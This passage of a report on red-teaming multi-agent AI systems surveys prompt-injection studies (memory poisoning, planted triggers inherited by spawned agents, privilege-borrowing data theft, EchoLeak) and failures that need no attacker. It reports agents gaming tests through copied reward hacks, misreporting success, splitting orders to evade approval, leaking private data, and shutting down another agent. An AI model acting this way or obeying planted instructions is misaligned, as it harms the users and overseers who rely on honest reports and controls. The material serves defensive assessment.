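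In the main test, a web page led the system to download and open a malicious file. Averaged across models, the malicious code ran in 45–64% of runs, depending on the set-up. Rates for individual combinations of model and set-up ranged from 2% to 100%. The true averages may be higher, because Triedman and colleagues seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files, and their figures for individual models give an AutoGen average of 67–77%. Hostile text in a screenshot also worked in 27–36% of AutoGen runs, so a filter that inspects only text would miss some attacks.

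Three older injection templates had success rates of only 0–1% on the same systems, in the four set-ups where Triedman and colleagues tried them. GPT-4o never ran such code when asked directly, but it did in 58–90% of the web runs. The new attack is still an indirect prompt injection in the broad sense, but unlike the older templates, it imitates the messages that agents use to coordinate. Three fixed templates are a weak baseline, and a determined attacker could probably have improved them. Even so, a tester who used only those templates would have given these systems a nearly perfect score.

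A refusal or warning by one agent did not always stop the attack. In some Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything harmful. The file agent then wrote its own malicious script, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. An assessor can detect such failures only by comparing what each agent read, what it concluded, and what it told the next agent.

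All four of those models are now several generations old. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on MultiAgentDojo, unprotected systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still carried out many of the attacks, while those built on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 carried out almost none. These results suggest that the newest models resist fixed, known attacks much better than their predecessors. But the tests used different tasks and attacks, so they don't measure how well newer models resist the false error message.

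Those tests suggest that the newest models resist fixed, known attacks much better than their predecessors. The tests used different tasks and attacks, though, so they don't measure progress against the false error message.

### Storage

Saved text can influence a session that starts long after the attacker's message arrived. The attacker needs only one successful write, and the run in which it happens may look normal. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a test with real email in which researchers connected a victim's inbox to an agent and sent messages from an account they controlled. The messages passed the spam filter, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user.

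That figure covers only the write to memory, not any harm that might follow. To test the whole route, an assessor needs at least two sessions, one in which the hostile text arrives and a later one with an unrelated request. The log has to include each write to memory, the source of the saved text, and each time an agent later loads it.

Planted text can also spread when an agent creates new agents during a task. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) assumes that an attacker has already compromised one agent and examines how far the damage can go. The study mainly uses OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. When an OpenClaw agent creates another agent with its own continuing conversation, the new agent receives a copy of its parent's context, including the chat history.

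Cai and colleagues told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a second agent to tell jokes about history, and never mentioned the file to that agent. The second agent still read out the file when it received a message containing "popcorn".

The copy also doesn't update when the parent's memory changes, so if someone deletes a planted instruction from the parent's memory, agents created earlier still have it. An assessor therefore has to record what each new agent receives when it is created and, after a clean-up, check every agent that is still running.

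Cai and colleagues reproduced the problems with models from five more vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, which suggests that the framework is more at fault than any one model. They report working demonstrations but no success rates. They also gave the main agent the popcorn rule themselves, so the experiment shows that instructions spread to new agents but doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each new agent from a short description of its role, so a planted instruction spreads only if the parent agent includes it.

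### Use of another agent's authority

The OMNI-LEAK experiments show how an attacker can get data that access controls should protect. Naik and colleagues gave their database agent a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The agent could open the private table only for users with the right privileges, so an attacker without them could not get the numbers through their own requests.

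The attacker instead plants text in the public table. When a privileged user later asks an ordinary question that retrieves this text, the database agent may query the private table with that user's rights. Its answer then includes a request to forward the numbers, which the orchestrator passes to the notification agent, and the notification agent sends the email. The access control works as designed throughout, because the user is allowed to read the private table.

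Each model was tested on ten planted texts in two versions, one of which used knowledge of the database's structure. With five user questions, three database sizes and ten repeats, that made 3,000 runs per model. Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the structure offers little protection. The results for GPT-4.1 mini fit this conclusion, as it leaked once in every 4–6 runs when the attacker knew the structure and once in every 7–9 when they did not. The results for GPT-4.1 fit less well, because its leak rate was roughly half to two thirds lower when the attacker did not know the structure, falling from once in 17–23 runs to once in 34–56.

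Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked by email when it filled every role, but with Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the system leaked once in every 6–16 runs. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, and the orchestrator did not detect it. With the roles reversed, leaks occurred in only two of six settings, at rates of one in 84 and one in 250. A strong orchestrator is therefore little protection if a weaker agent reads the hostile text first. Searching later messages for the attacker's wording would also miss the paraphrased instruction, so it is better for assessors to track a detail that any paraphrase must keep, such as the destination address.

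Naik and colleagues also compared a database agent working alone with the same agent under an orchestrator. Neither system could send email, so the attacker's goal was to copy private data into the public table. Adding the orchestrator made GPT-4.1 leak about three to five times as often, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash leak slightly less often. Sonnet 4 never leaked alone but leaked once in every 78–500 runs with the orchestrator, although this rests on only a few leaks. So although every attempt at email theft failed against Sonnet 4, it could still be made to leak data another way.

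In OpenClaw, the planted instruction may not need to reach another specialist. Cai and colleagues found that new agents receive almost every tool by default, whatever their role. After enabling command-line access, they got a newly created agent to run a program disguised as a music file and set it to start at each login. They also told one agent to shut down another created by the same parent, and it complied. A planted instruction that caused an agent to shut down a monitoring agent could remove a safeguard.

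For each sensitive tool call, the log should record the agent that made it, the person whose permissions it used, and the message that led to it. If the log recorded only the user's name, the OMNI-LEAK theft would look like an authorised query.

### Action

The surest evidence of a harmful action is a record made by the tool that would carry it out. Triedman and colleagues modified the code-running agent to write a unique marker to a file instead of running the malicious program. As a backup, a server listened for any connection the program tried to open. They also asked GPT-4o mini to find successful attacks by reading the logs, but it missed far too many.

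The assessor also has to decide what counts as harm. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the expected data reached the attacker's address, so private data sent to a wrong address counted as a failed attack. That is a sensible measure of what the attacker gained, but if the protected property is "customer records never leave the company", an email to either address violates it.

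Attacks can also do damage without leaking anything. In the OMNI-LEAK tests, hostile text in the database lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on ordinary questions from 100% to 62–76%.

### Demonstrations on deployed products

Researchers have found similar routes in commercial products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send company data to an outsider. The attack bypassed several defenses, including Microsoft's injection detector and the feature that removes suspicious links. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) explains that the assistant placed the data inside a link's web address, and a request to that address delivered it to the attacker's server. An assessor who watched only the email tool would have missed the leak, because the harmful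 action was displaying a link.

The security group Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak is evidence of how a planted instruction could enter a widely used assistant and lead to a harmful action, but it did not depend on one agent passing text to another.

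In 2025, AppOmni, a security firm that also sells monitoring for multi-agent systems, showed that a planted instruction could trigger unauthorised actions in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a business platform with many agents, even with the platform's protections switched on. The attack relied on default settings rather than a programming error. The platform grouped agents into teams whose members could find and recruit each other, so a low-privileged agent could recruit a more powerful one. The Hacker News (2025) lists copying company data, changing records and raising an attacker's privileges among the possible results. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. The case closely resembles the company assistant's leak.

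The four findings that The Next Web grouped together in July 2026 differ more than its headline suggests. One is the email test described above. Another concerns Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which has nine built-in tasks that each start at the click of a button. The assistant does not check that the click came from the user. The security firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

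The Hacker News (2026) points out that this attack needs a rogue extension that can already run a script on Claude's website, and that in the default mode the user still has to approve the task. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the reading happens silently. In May, Anthropic had limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' objection that this limited what callers could ask for without restricting who could ask. The attack plants no text, so a filter for hostile instructions would have nothing to inspect.

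In the third finding, the attack enters through the model itself. A team at the security firm Semgrep trained a freely downloadable model on ten tainted examples, which took about an hour and cost less than £75. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even in response to new requests. Because this behaviour came from training, investigators could not trace its source from logs of incoming text.

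The fourth is a survey of connectors, the links between assistants and services such as Gmail or Slack, and it involved no attack. The firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Their vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, including its first four that could destroy data. A list of entry points can therefore be out of date within weeks, though the survey doesn't show that any of the changes were hostile.

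In August 2026 the security firm Zenity demonstrated attacks on five browser agents, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Gemini in Chrome. CTech reports that the agents followed instructions hidden in content they read and used the victim's identity, permissions and connected accounts to carry them out.

### Injections found in the wild

Evidence of actual attempts is more limited than evidence from demonstrations. The clearest count comes from Microsoft's Defender security team, which reviewed AI-related links in email for 60 days. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, the team found more than 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries to plant instructions in assistants' memories. Microsoft calls this technique AI Recommendation Poisoning. The count covers only email, so it excludes instructions planted on web pages or in shared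 documents. It also does not show how many assistants saved the instructions or gave different advice as a result.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to target AI agents in this way. An assessor can therefore treat planted instructions as a realistic threat, but cannot use these reports to estimate how often such attacks succeed against deployed multi-agent systems.

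## What can go wrong when nobody is attacking?

A multi-agent system can do serious harm even when none of its inputs are malicious. Suppose a manager asks the company assistant to remove duplicate customer records before a mailing. The records agent finds a father and son with the same name and address, treats them as one person and deletes the son's order history. The mailing list now contains no duplicates, so the task counts as a success. A tester would notice the loss only by comparing the whole database before and after the run.

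A task score can show that the agents reached the requested result, but not whether they did anything damaging or forbidden along the way. According to *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, agent benchmarks commonly emphasise task completion and tool use, and often check for safe behaviour only indirectly or after the task has ended. Several agents working together can also end up following a harmful course of action that no single agent chose.

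### Six ways a group of agents can fail

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six failure modes in systems where one organisation controls every agent. The report, from Australia's Gradient Institute, focuses on agents that fail because they lack some ability, although the sixth failure mode involves agents that pursue their own targets too well.

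| Failure mode | How it happens | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | A capable agent makes an unexpected error, and later agents build on it without questioning it. | Put one wrong figure into a simulated run and measure the damage at the end. Vary wording and number formats to find the errors that could start a cascade. |
| Communication failures | A message is vague or incomplete, and the receiver guesses the rest. | Search message logs for ambiguous terms and ignored requests. Change the phrasing and length limits, and count how often agents ask for clarification. |
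| Monoculture collapse | Agents that use the same or similar models have the same blind spots. | Give every agent the same unfamiliar cases and compare the answers. |
| Conformity bias | Agents go along with a confident colleague, and each agreement puts more pressure on the rest. | Show agents a wrong majority view and count how often they abandon a correct answer. |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another agent knows or will do. | Ask each agent to predict the others' next actions, then compare the predictions with events. |
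| Mixed-motive dynamics | Each agent meets its own target at the organisation's expense. | Simulate months of work and track each agent's target alongside the organisation's results. |

Two examples show that the right repair depends on the cause of the failure. In one, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents order materials, book overtime and hire trucks for ten times the real demand. In the other, a power grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. The agent that writes public announcements thinks the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. Better chart reading would prevent the first failure, but the second needs clearer agreement about what messages mean.

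In the mixed-motive example, an agent gets round a human control. One agent has to keep products in stock, and another has to limit the money tied up in stock. When the second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents can meet their targets while the company loses its bulk discounts and some of its control over spending.

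Reid and colleagues invented these examples and note that public reports of real failures are scarce. Their list therefore helps an assessor decide what to test, but it doesn't show how common each failure is.

### Why three reviewers may not be three checks

Organisations can add reviewing agents to catch errors, but extra reviewers help less when they share blind spots. Suppose three agents review every action the company assistant proposes, and the system blocks an action if any of them objects. Each reviewer misses 10% of forbidden actions. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same forbidden action is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so one in 1,000 gets through.

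Now suppose all three reviewers run on one model that can't recognise 50 of the 1,000 actions as forbidden, so all three miss those 50. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the other two, so its miss rate is still 10%. The chance that all three miss a particular one of the 950 is (50/950)³, or about 0.00015, which adds only 0.14 of an action on average. About 50 forbidden actions get through in total, 50 times as many as before.

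More generally, suppose a share *s* of forbidden actions falls in the common blind spot and each reviewer misses a share *q* of the rest. Then the share that all *n* reviewers miss is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not *s*, so even a hundred copies of the same reviewer would let the 50 actions through.

A component test would find a 10% miss rate for each reviewer in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester can give all three reviewers the same forbidden actions, stop them from reading one another's verdicts, and count the actions that all three miss. Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring how similar the agents' answers are, but they warn that agents may express the same idea in different words and so look more diverse than they are. Using models from different developers may help, but these models often have overlapping training data and similar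 designs.

### How one cheat spreads

Agents that can read one another's work can also copy its faults. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and analysis were fixed before they began (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session in each round as one agent.

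Each agent received a programming problem with a test file in which one expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited changing or bypassing the tests and writing code for particular test inputs. Agents that could not complete the task were to stop and explain why. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer, were cheating. This is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. A score based on those tests would count the cheats as successes and the honest solutions as failures.

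When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the increase from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and this sentence was enough to produce the first cheats. When agents had the sentence and an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Lone agents given the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

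A later experiment gives a better estimate of how much exposure increases cheating, because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record contained no accepted cheats and in 86% when it contained one. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the copying rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. The reviewer ran on the same model as those agents, so agents that share a model don't always share a blind spot. This experiment had no comparison group of agents that hadn't seen a cheat, so it is hard to say how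 many of the 59 would have cheated anyway.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which fits the drop after the audit. They can also learn a method from the record, which contains code that passes when every honest solution has failed. They can still learn that method from a cheat labeled "rejected", so removing the cheat from the record may be safer than relabeling it, though Vaid has not tested this.

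Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted.

To test how far cheating spreads from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

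Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

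The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The other five frontier models were all from OpenAI, and one, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for about four fifths of the agents. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are strong evidence that testing an agent alone can miss cheating that appears in a group, but they don't show how often a first cheat arises in deployed systems. For the company assistant, an assessor could plant a note in shared memory describing a refund that skipped a required check and was marked "resolved", then see whether later refunds skip the check too.

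### Private data that never reaches the final answer

Agents also pass on more private data than a task needs, even when they have no bad example to copy. The AgentLeak figures given earlier combined attacked and ordinary runs. In the 2,485 runs without an attacker, El Yagoubi and colleagues found private data in 26.6% of final answers, but shared memory exposed it in 46.4% of runs and messages between agents in 69.3%. Messages exposed it at about the same rate in attacked runs (66–71%), so the attacks explain little of the exposure. It probably happens because agents hand over the full context of a task when they delegate part of it. The typical scenario had 29 private fields, and the task needed three of them.

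A smaller set of runs without attacks gave much lower rates for messages, 28% to 35% across four software frameworks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but their own figure of 69.3% without an attacker contradicts this. The choice of scenarios or the set-up seems a better explanation. Either way, an assessor can't take a rate from this benchmark and apply it to another system.

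Checking or filtering final answers does little to stop agents from exposing private data internally. Across all Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, 3.3% of final answers exposed private data, while agents exposed it in their messages in 28.1% of runs. In a separate set of scenarios without attacks, an output filter cut exposure in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal exposure at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a prototype that removed unnecessary private fields from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, some with attacks, it lowered internal exposure from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

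Over-sharing is more directly harmful when the agents represent different people. In *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each agent holds private information that is relevant to the deal. In one task, a commissioner's agent has to conceal a planned data centre while negotiating over renewable energy, but it hints at a huge new project to explain why the deal is urgent. When told which items to keep secret and the consequences of disclosing them, GPT-5 still leaked 25.0% of the items and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. Without that instruction, the rates were 35.1% and 56.0%.

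Most of these leaks were partial. For GPT-5, partial leaks made up 20 of the 25 percentage points. GPT-5 also judged every conversation, including its own, which is another limitation. Leakage tended to rise with task completion, so choosing a model by its task score could favour one that reveals more. The benchmark may strengthen that link, because Juneja and colleagues built each task to be solvable if every agent knew the others' secrets.

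### Hazards that financial task scores miss

Financial benchmarks usually reward accurate answers and investment returns. *From Tasks to Teams* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces M-SAEA, a method for auditing a whole team of agents. It applies ten probes at four levels: the model, the workflow, the interaction between agents, and the system as a whole. It then produces risk scores from 0 to 100 with a written explanation. The paper tests M-SAEA with six models on financial management, online-shop automation and transaction services.

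According to *From Tasks to Teams*, the audit caught most unsafe runs and raised few false alarms. It also found three hazards that leaderboard scores did not reveal. One was outdated information, as when an agent trades on a price that was correct ten minutes ago.

Multi-agent systems can also fail through a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of separate actions. Suppose an account holds £1,000 and two agents check it at the same moment. Each sees enough money for an £800 payment and makes one, so the account is overdrawn even though both agents followed their rule of checking the balance first. Tests that run one request at a time can't reveal this error, so a tester has to send overlapping requests and vary their timing.

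The third hazard was that the system could fail when outside services are under stress. For example, if a payment service processes a payment but is too slow to confirm it, an agent might pay again.

### When is an ordinary fault a safety failure?

Double payments and outdated prices are familiar software faults, and many of Reid and colleagues' failure modes begin as ordinary errors. An assessment can separate safety failures from reliability faults by checking whether an error violates a stated protected property. An outdated price that makes a weekly report slightly wrong is a reliability fault. But if the company has stated that no agent may trade on a price more than a minute old, a trade that breaks this rule is a safety failure, even if it makes money.

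The same run can pass or fail depending on how the property is worded. An agent that sends a full customer record to another agent in the company complies with the rule "customer records never leave the company" but violates the rule "each agent receives only the fields its task needs". A rule requiring approval for each order above $10,000 would not catch the split purchases of $9,999, but a weekly limit on total spending could.

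This reply depends on how complete the list of properties is. If nobody wrote a rule about deleting customer records, the assessor might treat the son's lost order history as a minor error or fail to look for it. An assessor therefore also needs to review some successful runs without a checklist and turn any unexpected harm into a new property to test.

### How to test for harm without an attacker

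Rare faults may never appear if the tester waits for them to arise naturally. A fault that occurs in one run in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. The tester can instead seed a fault in every run, such as a wrong figure, a delayed tool or a message with a missing detail, and measure how often it leads to harm. To estimate the overall risk, the tester also needs to know how often the fault occurs naturally, which usually has to come from the logs of a pilot or a live system.

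Repeated runs are still necessary because agents may respond differently to the same fault. Reid and colleagues also recommend varying the wording of the agents' instructions, in case small changes alter how the group behaves. The comparison should include runs without the seeded fault. *EAIR* (2026), an audit of multi-agent systems for businesses, included such runs and tied its findings to specific steps in the log. In one workflow, every auditing model it tried under the full procedure also reported problems in the runs without a seeded fault. The workflow had lost the record of where information came from, so those runs contained an unintended fault.

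As with attacks, the best evidence of harm is a record of what the agents did. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) bases most of its verdicts on the values in executed tool calls, which software can compare with a numerical limit. Three types of harm, such as leaving out a risk, depend on wording, so it uses a judge from outside the eight model families under test. It reports separately how often agents take no action, because inaction does not show that an agent can do the task safely.

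Other harms are visible only in the full trace, including messages between agents and writes to memory. Language models can search these logs, but Reid and colleagues advise checking the models' verdicts against human judgments and repeating this check whenever the system changes. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. For cascading errors, they suggest timing how long a human manager takes to trace the damage to the original mistake, since the other agents keep acting on that mistake in the meantime.

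The tester then has to grade the harm by severity. AgentLeak includes a scale that gives a diagnosis or social security number a weight of 1.0, a salary 0.8 and a phone number 0.5. But El Yagoubi and colleagues could not apply the scale to their main results, because their logs recorded only whether each channel had leaked, not which fields were exposed. A tester therefore has to record the exposed fields, starting with the first run.

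## How is the scope of an assessment set?

The scope of an assessment is a written record of what the testers will attack, which attacker they will imitate, how hard they will try and what will count as a failure. These choices can determine the result. The company assistant leaks customer records when a hostile complaint reaches the messenger. A tester could still pass the assistant by testing the messenger alone, by assuming that attackers can't file complaints, or by stopping after ten runs without a leak. Testers may have good reasons for such choices, because nobody can test everything, but a reader can't interpret a pass without knowing what the choices were.

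### The system and its versions

An assessor starts by deciding what belongs to the system. For the company assistant, that means the four agents, their tools, the shared memory and any filters between them. If the boundary leaves out the shared memory, every test session starts with that memory empty, so the tests will miss an instruction that an agent saves in March and follows in June.

The tested version also has to match the one in use. *AI security testing*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises testers to use the same models, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live system. It also advises sending attacks through the system's normal interface, so that they go through the same filters as real input.

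Small differences between the system tested and the system in use can change the result of an assessment. In the OMNI-LEAK experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing by email when it filled every role, but the system did leak when GPT-4.1 mini worked under a Sonnet 4 orchestrator. If a company tested the first arrangement and then switched to the cheaper model, its passing result would no longer apply to the system it runs. The ServiceNow attack relied on default settings, so a test on a locked-down copy could have missed it.

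Yang and colleagues list eight features of a multi-agent system that can change how far an attack gets:

- which agents can talk to each other
- what a message records about its origin
- which models and roles the agents have
- how agents combine their work
- where the system stores information
- who may join
- which agents hold powerful tools
- who can see what happens

They recommend stating which of these differ between tested configurations and recording, for each run, the model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the checker that decides whether an attack succeeded. For example, a checker that detects only exact copies of a customer record would pass a run in which the messenger leaked a paraphrase.

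### Protected properties

The next decision is which properties the system must keep and whom they protect. This assessment of the company assistant uses two:

- Customer data goes to an outside address only if a member of staff asked for it to go there.
- A customer record changes only if a member of staff asked for that change.

With slightly different wording, the assistant could pass the assessment despite a successful attack. If the second property instead required that records change only through the approved database tool, a planted instruction could make the records agent use that tool to replace a customer's delivery address without violating the property. If the first property protected only the company's trade secrets, the leak would not violate it.

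If testers find a harm that no property covers, they should add one and record that the scope changed during the assessment.

### The attacker's position and powers

Yang and colleagues describe each attack by where the attacker starts, which parts of the system the attacker's influence passes through, and what fails as a result. Their scheme has four starting positions:

- An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page or a complaint.
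- A user-level attacker works through an authorised account, as a dishonest employee might.
- A member attacker controls one or more of the agents.
- An infrastructure attacker controls a shared component, such as the orchestrator, the shared memory or the logs.

For the company assistant, the external attacker matters most, because anyone can send it an email. If the scope named only the dishonest employee, testers would type hostile requests to the orchestrator and never test the complaint field. An assessor who picks a popular benchmark may also miss the external attacker and test against a member attacker, who already controls an agent. That setting was among the most common in the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited.

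Two attackers in the same position can differ greatly in what they know and can do. One outsider may be able to submit only a single complaint without knowing how the assistant works, while another may know every agent's name and send a hundred messages over several months. In the OMNI-LEAK tests, knowing the database's structure helped attackers against GPT-4.1. OWASP advises assuming that attackers know the published attacks, so a system should not pass on the grounds that its attackers might not know them.

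The number of agents an attacker controls can also matter. Classical methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers guarantee a sound result only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. With seven voting agents, an assessor can rely on this guarantee if the scope assumes at most two compromised agents, but needs other evidence if it assumes three. Yang and colleagues point out that in systems that create new agents as they work, the assumed fraction means little unless the scope also defines who counts as a participant.

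### Interfaces and risks

Yang and colleagues define an interaction interface as a point where information, authority or a decision passes through the system, or where a safeguard can intervene. Their scheme has six interfaces. The first four roughly match the stages by which a planted instruction leads to a harmful action, and the other two cover group decisions and safeguards.

| Interface | What happens there | In the company assistant |
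|---|---|---|
| Admission | Content or a new participant enters. | The reader opens an email, or the records agent retrieves a complaint. |
| Message transfer | One agent's output reaches another. | The orchestrator sends the complaint text to the messenger. |
| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step or session. | An agent loads a case note that another agent saved. |
| Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates a power or uses one. | The messenger sends an email, or the records agent changes a field. |
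| Collective commitment | Several agents' outputs become one decision. | Nothing at present, because the agents do not vote. |
| Detection and intervention | A safeguard observes, blocks or repairs. | An alert reports an email to an unfamiliar address. |

If testers examine only admission, they might measure how many hostile emails a filter blocks. Complaints come from the company's own database and may bypass that filter, so testers would learn nothing about the leak from a high score. If testers examine only the final action, they can't tell where a failed attack stopped.

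The scheme ends with seven kinds of system-level failure. One run can involve several of them.

| Risk | What fails | Relevance to the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Hostile influence spreads beyond the agent or context it entered. | Testers record how far each planted text travels. |
| Independence | Agents that should provide separate evidence depend on each other. | It would matter if the company added reviewing agents. |
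| Collective decisions | An attacker corrupts a vote or another group decision. | It does not apply without voting. |
| Trajectory and goals | Interaction redirects the system beyond an authorised limit. | A planted note could gradually change how the agents handle refunds. |
| Confidentiality | Information reaches someone who should not have it. | The messenger emails records to an outsider. |
| Authorisation across agents | Delegated authority produces an effect outside its original purpose. | A web page's text leads the records agent to change an address. |
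| Availability | One attack degrades a shared service for other agents. | A flood of requests could block the database. |

Published evidence is uneven across these risks. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on attacks that redirect a group's goals or interfere with shared resources, so an assessor will probably have to design those tests from scratch. They also warn against inferring the risk from the name of the attack. For example, a "memory poisoning" test that only confirms a write to memory does not show a confidentiality breach.

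### Authority and exclusions

A list of each agent's own tools can understate what an attacker could do through that agent. The company's reader can open pages and emails but can't change anything itself. Its text can still pass through the orchestrator to the messenger and the records agent, so an assessor who looked only at the reader's own tools might wrongly call it low-risk and leave it out. For each agent, the scope should therefore list every action it can take itself or influence through other agents.

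The test account matters for the same reason. The OMNI-LEAK theft depends on the access rights of the person asking the question, so a system tested only with a trainee's restricted account would pass. The company assistant's tests should use an account with the widest access any staff member has.

Human approval is harder to classify. A company might treat any change a manager approves as authorised, but then an attack would count as a pass whenever the manager clicked "yes". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that an approval screen may show only "Update customer record" while hiding a direct change to the live database. OWASP recommends attacking the approval step too, for instance with urgent wording or so many requests that reviewers stop reading them.

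Companies usually start by excluding outside suppliers' systems from the scope. A company may have no right to attack its email provider's servers, but it can replace the provider's tool with a stand-in that returns hostile text or has a hostile description. Excluding the servers leaves attacks on them untested, but excluding everything the tool returns would also leave out an entry point that real attackers can use.

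OWASP advises assessors to set minimum coverage in advance and to report any untested category as a finding. Assessors following that advice would list hostile tool descriptions as "not tested" alongside any leaks they found. Otherwise, a reader could easily assume that the category had been tested and no problems were found.

### Attack budget, severity and stopping

The attack budget sets the number and kinds of attacks the testers try and how much effort they use. A small budget makes a pass more likely because it can easily miss a rare failure. In the OMNI-LEAK tests, o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 runs. If that is its true rate, the chance of seeing at least one leak is about 3% in 100 runs and about 63% in another 3,000.

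The testers also have to divide their runs between variants (different hostile texts) and repeats of the same text. Suppose one text in 100 works, and it works every time. With 200 runs, trying 20 texts ten times each gives an 18% chance of finding one that works, while trying 200 texts once each gives an 87% chance. But if every text has a 1% chance of working on each run, the division doesn't matter, and either plan has an 87% chance of finding one that works. Repeats are most useful for measuring how reliably a known attack works.

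An assessment can run many tests and still miss a vulnerability if it uses the wrong attacks. Triedman and colleagues tried older attack templates, and thousands more runs with those templates would not have revealed that false status reports could break the same systems.

The severity scale determines which successful attacks count as failures. OWASP suggests four severity factors for agents: how much the agent can do without approval, whether the attack's effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. A hostile note in shared memory would rate much higher on these factors than on a scale that counts only immediate damage, where it would count as harmless until an agent acted on it.

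OWASP considers a test failed if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. A successful attack can count as a pass if an alert would let staff respond in time. That might be reasonable for a changed delivery address, which staff can restore before the parcel leaves, but it is much harder to defend for customer records that have already reached an outsider's inbox. Because the rule depends on how much risk a company will accept, two companies with identical results could reach opposite verdicts. OWASP adds that testers should not dismiss a severe outcome just because it was rare.

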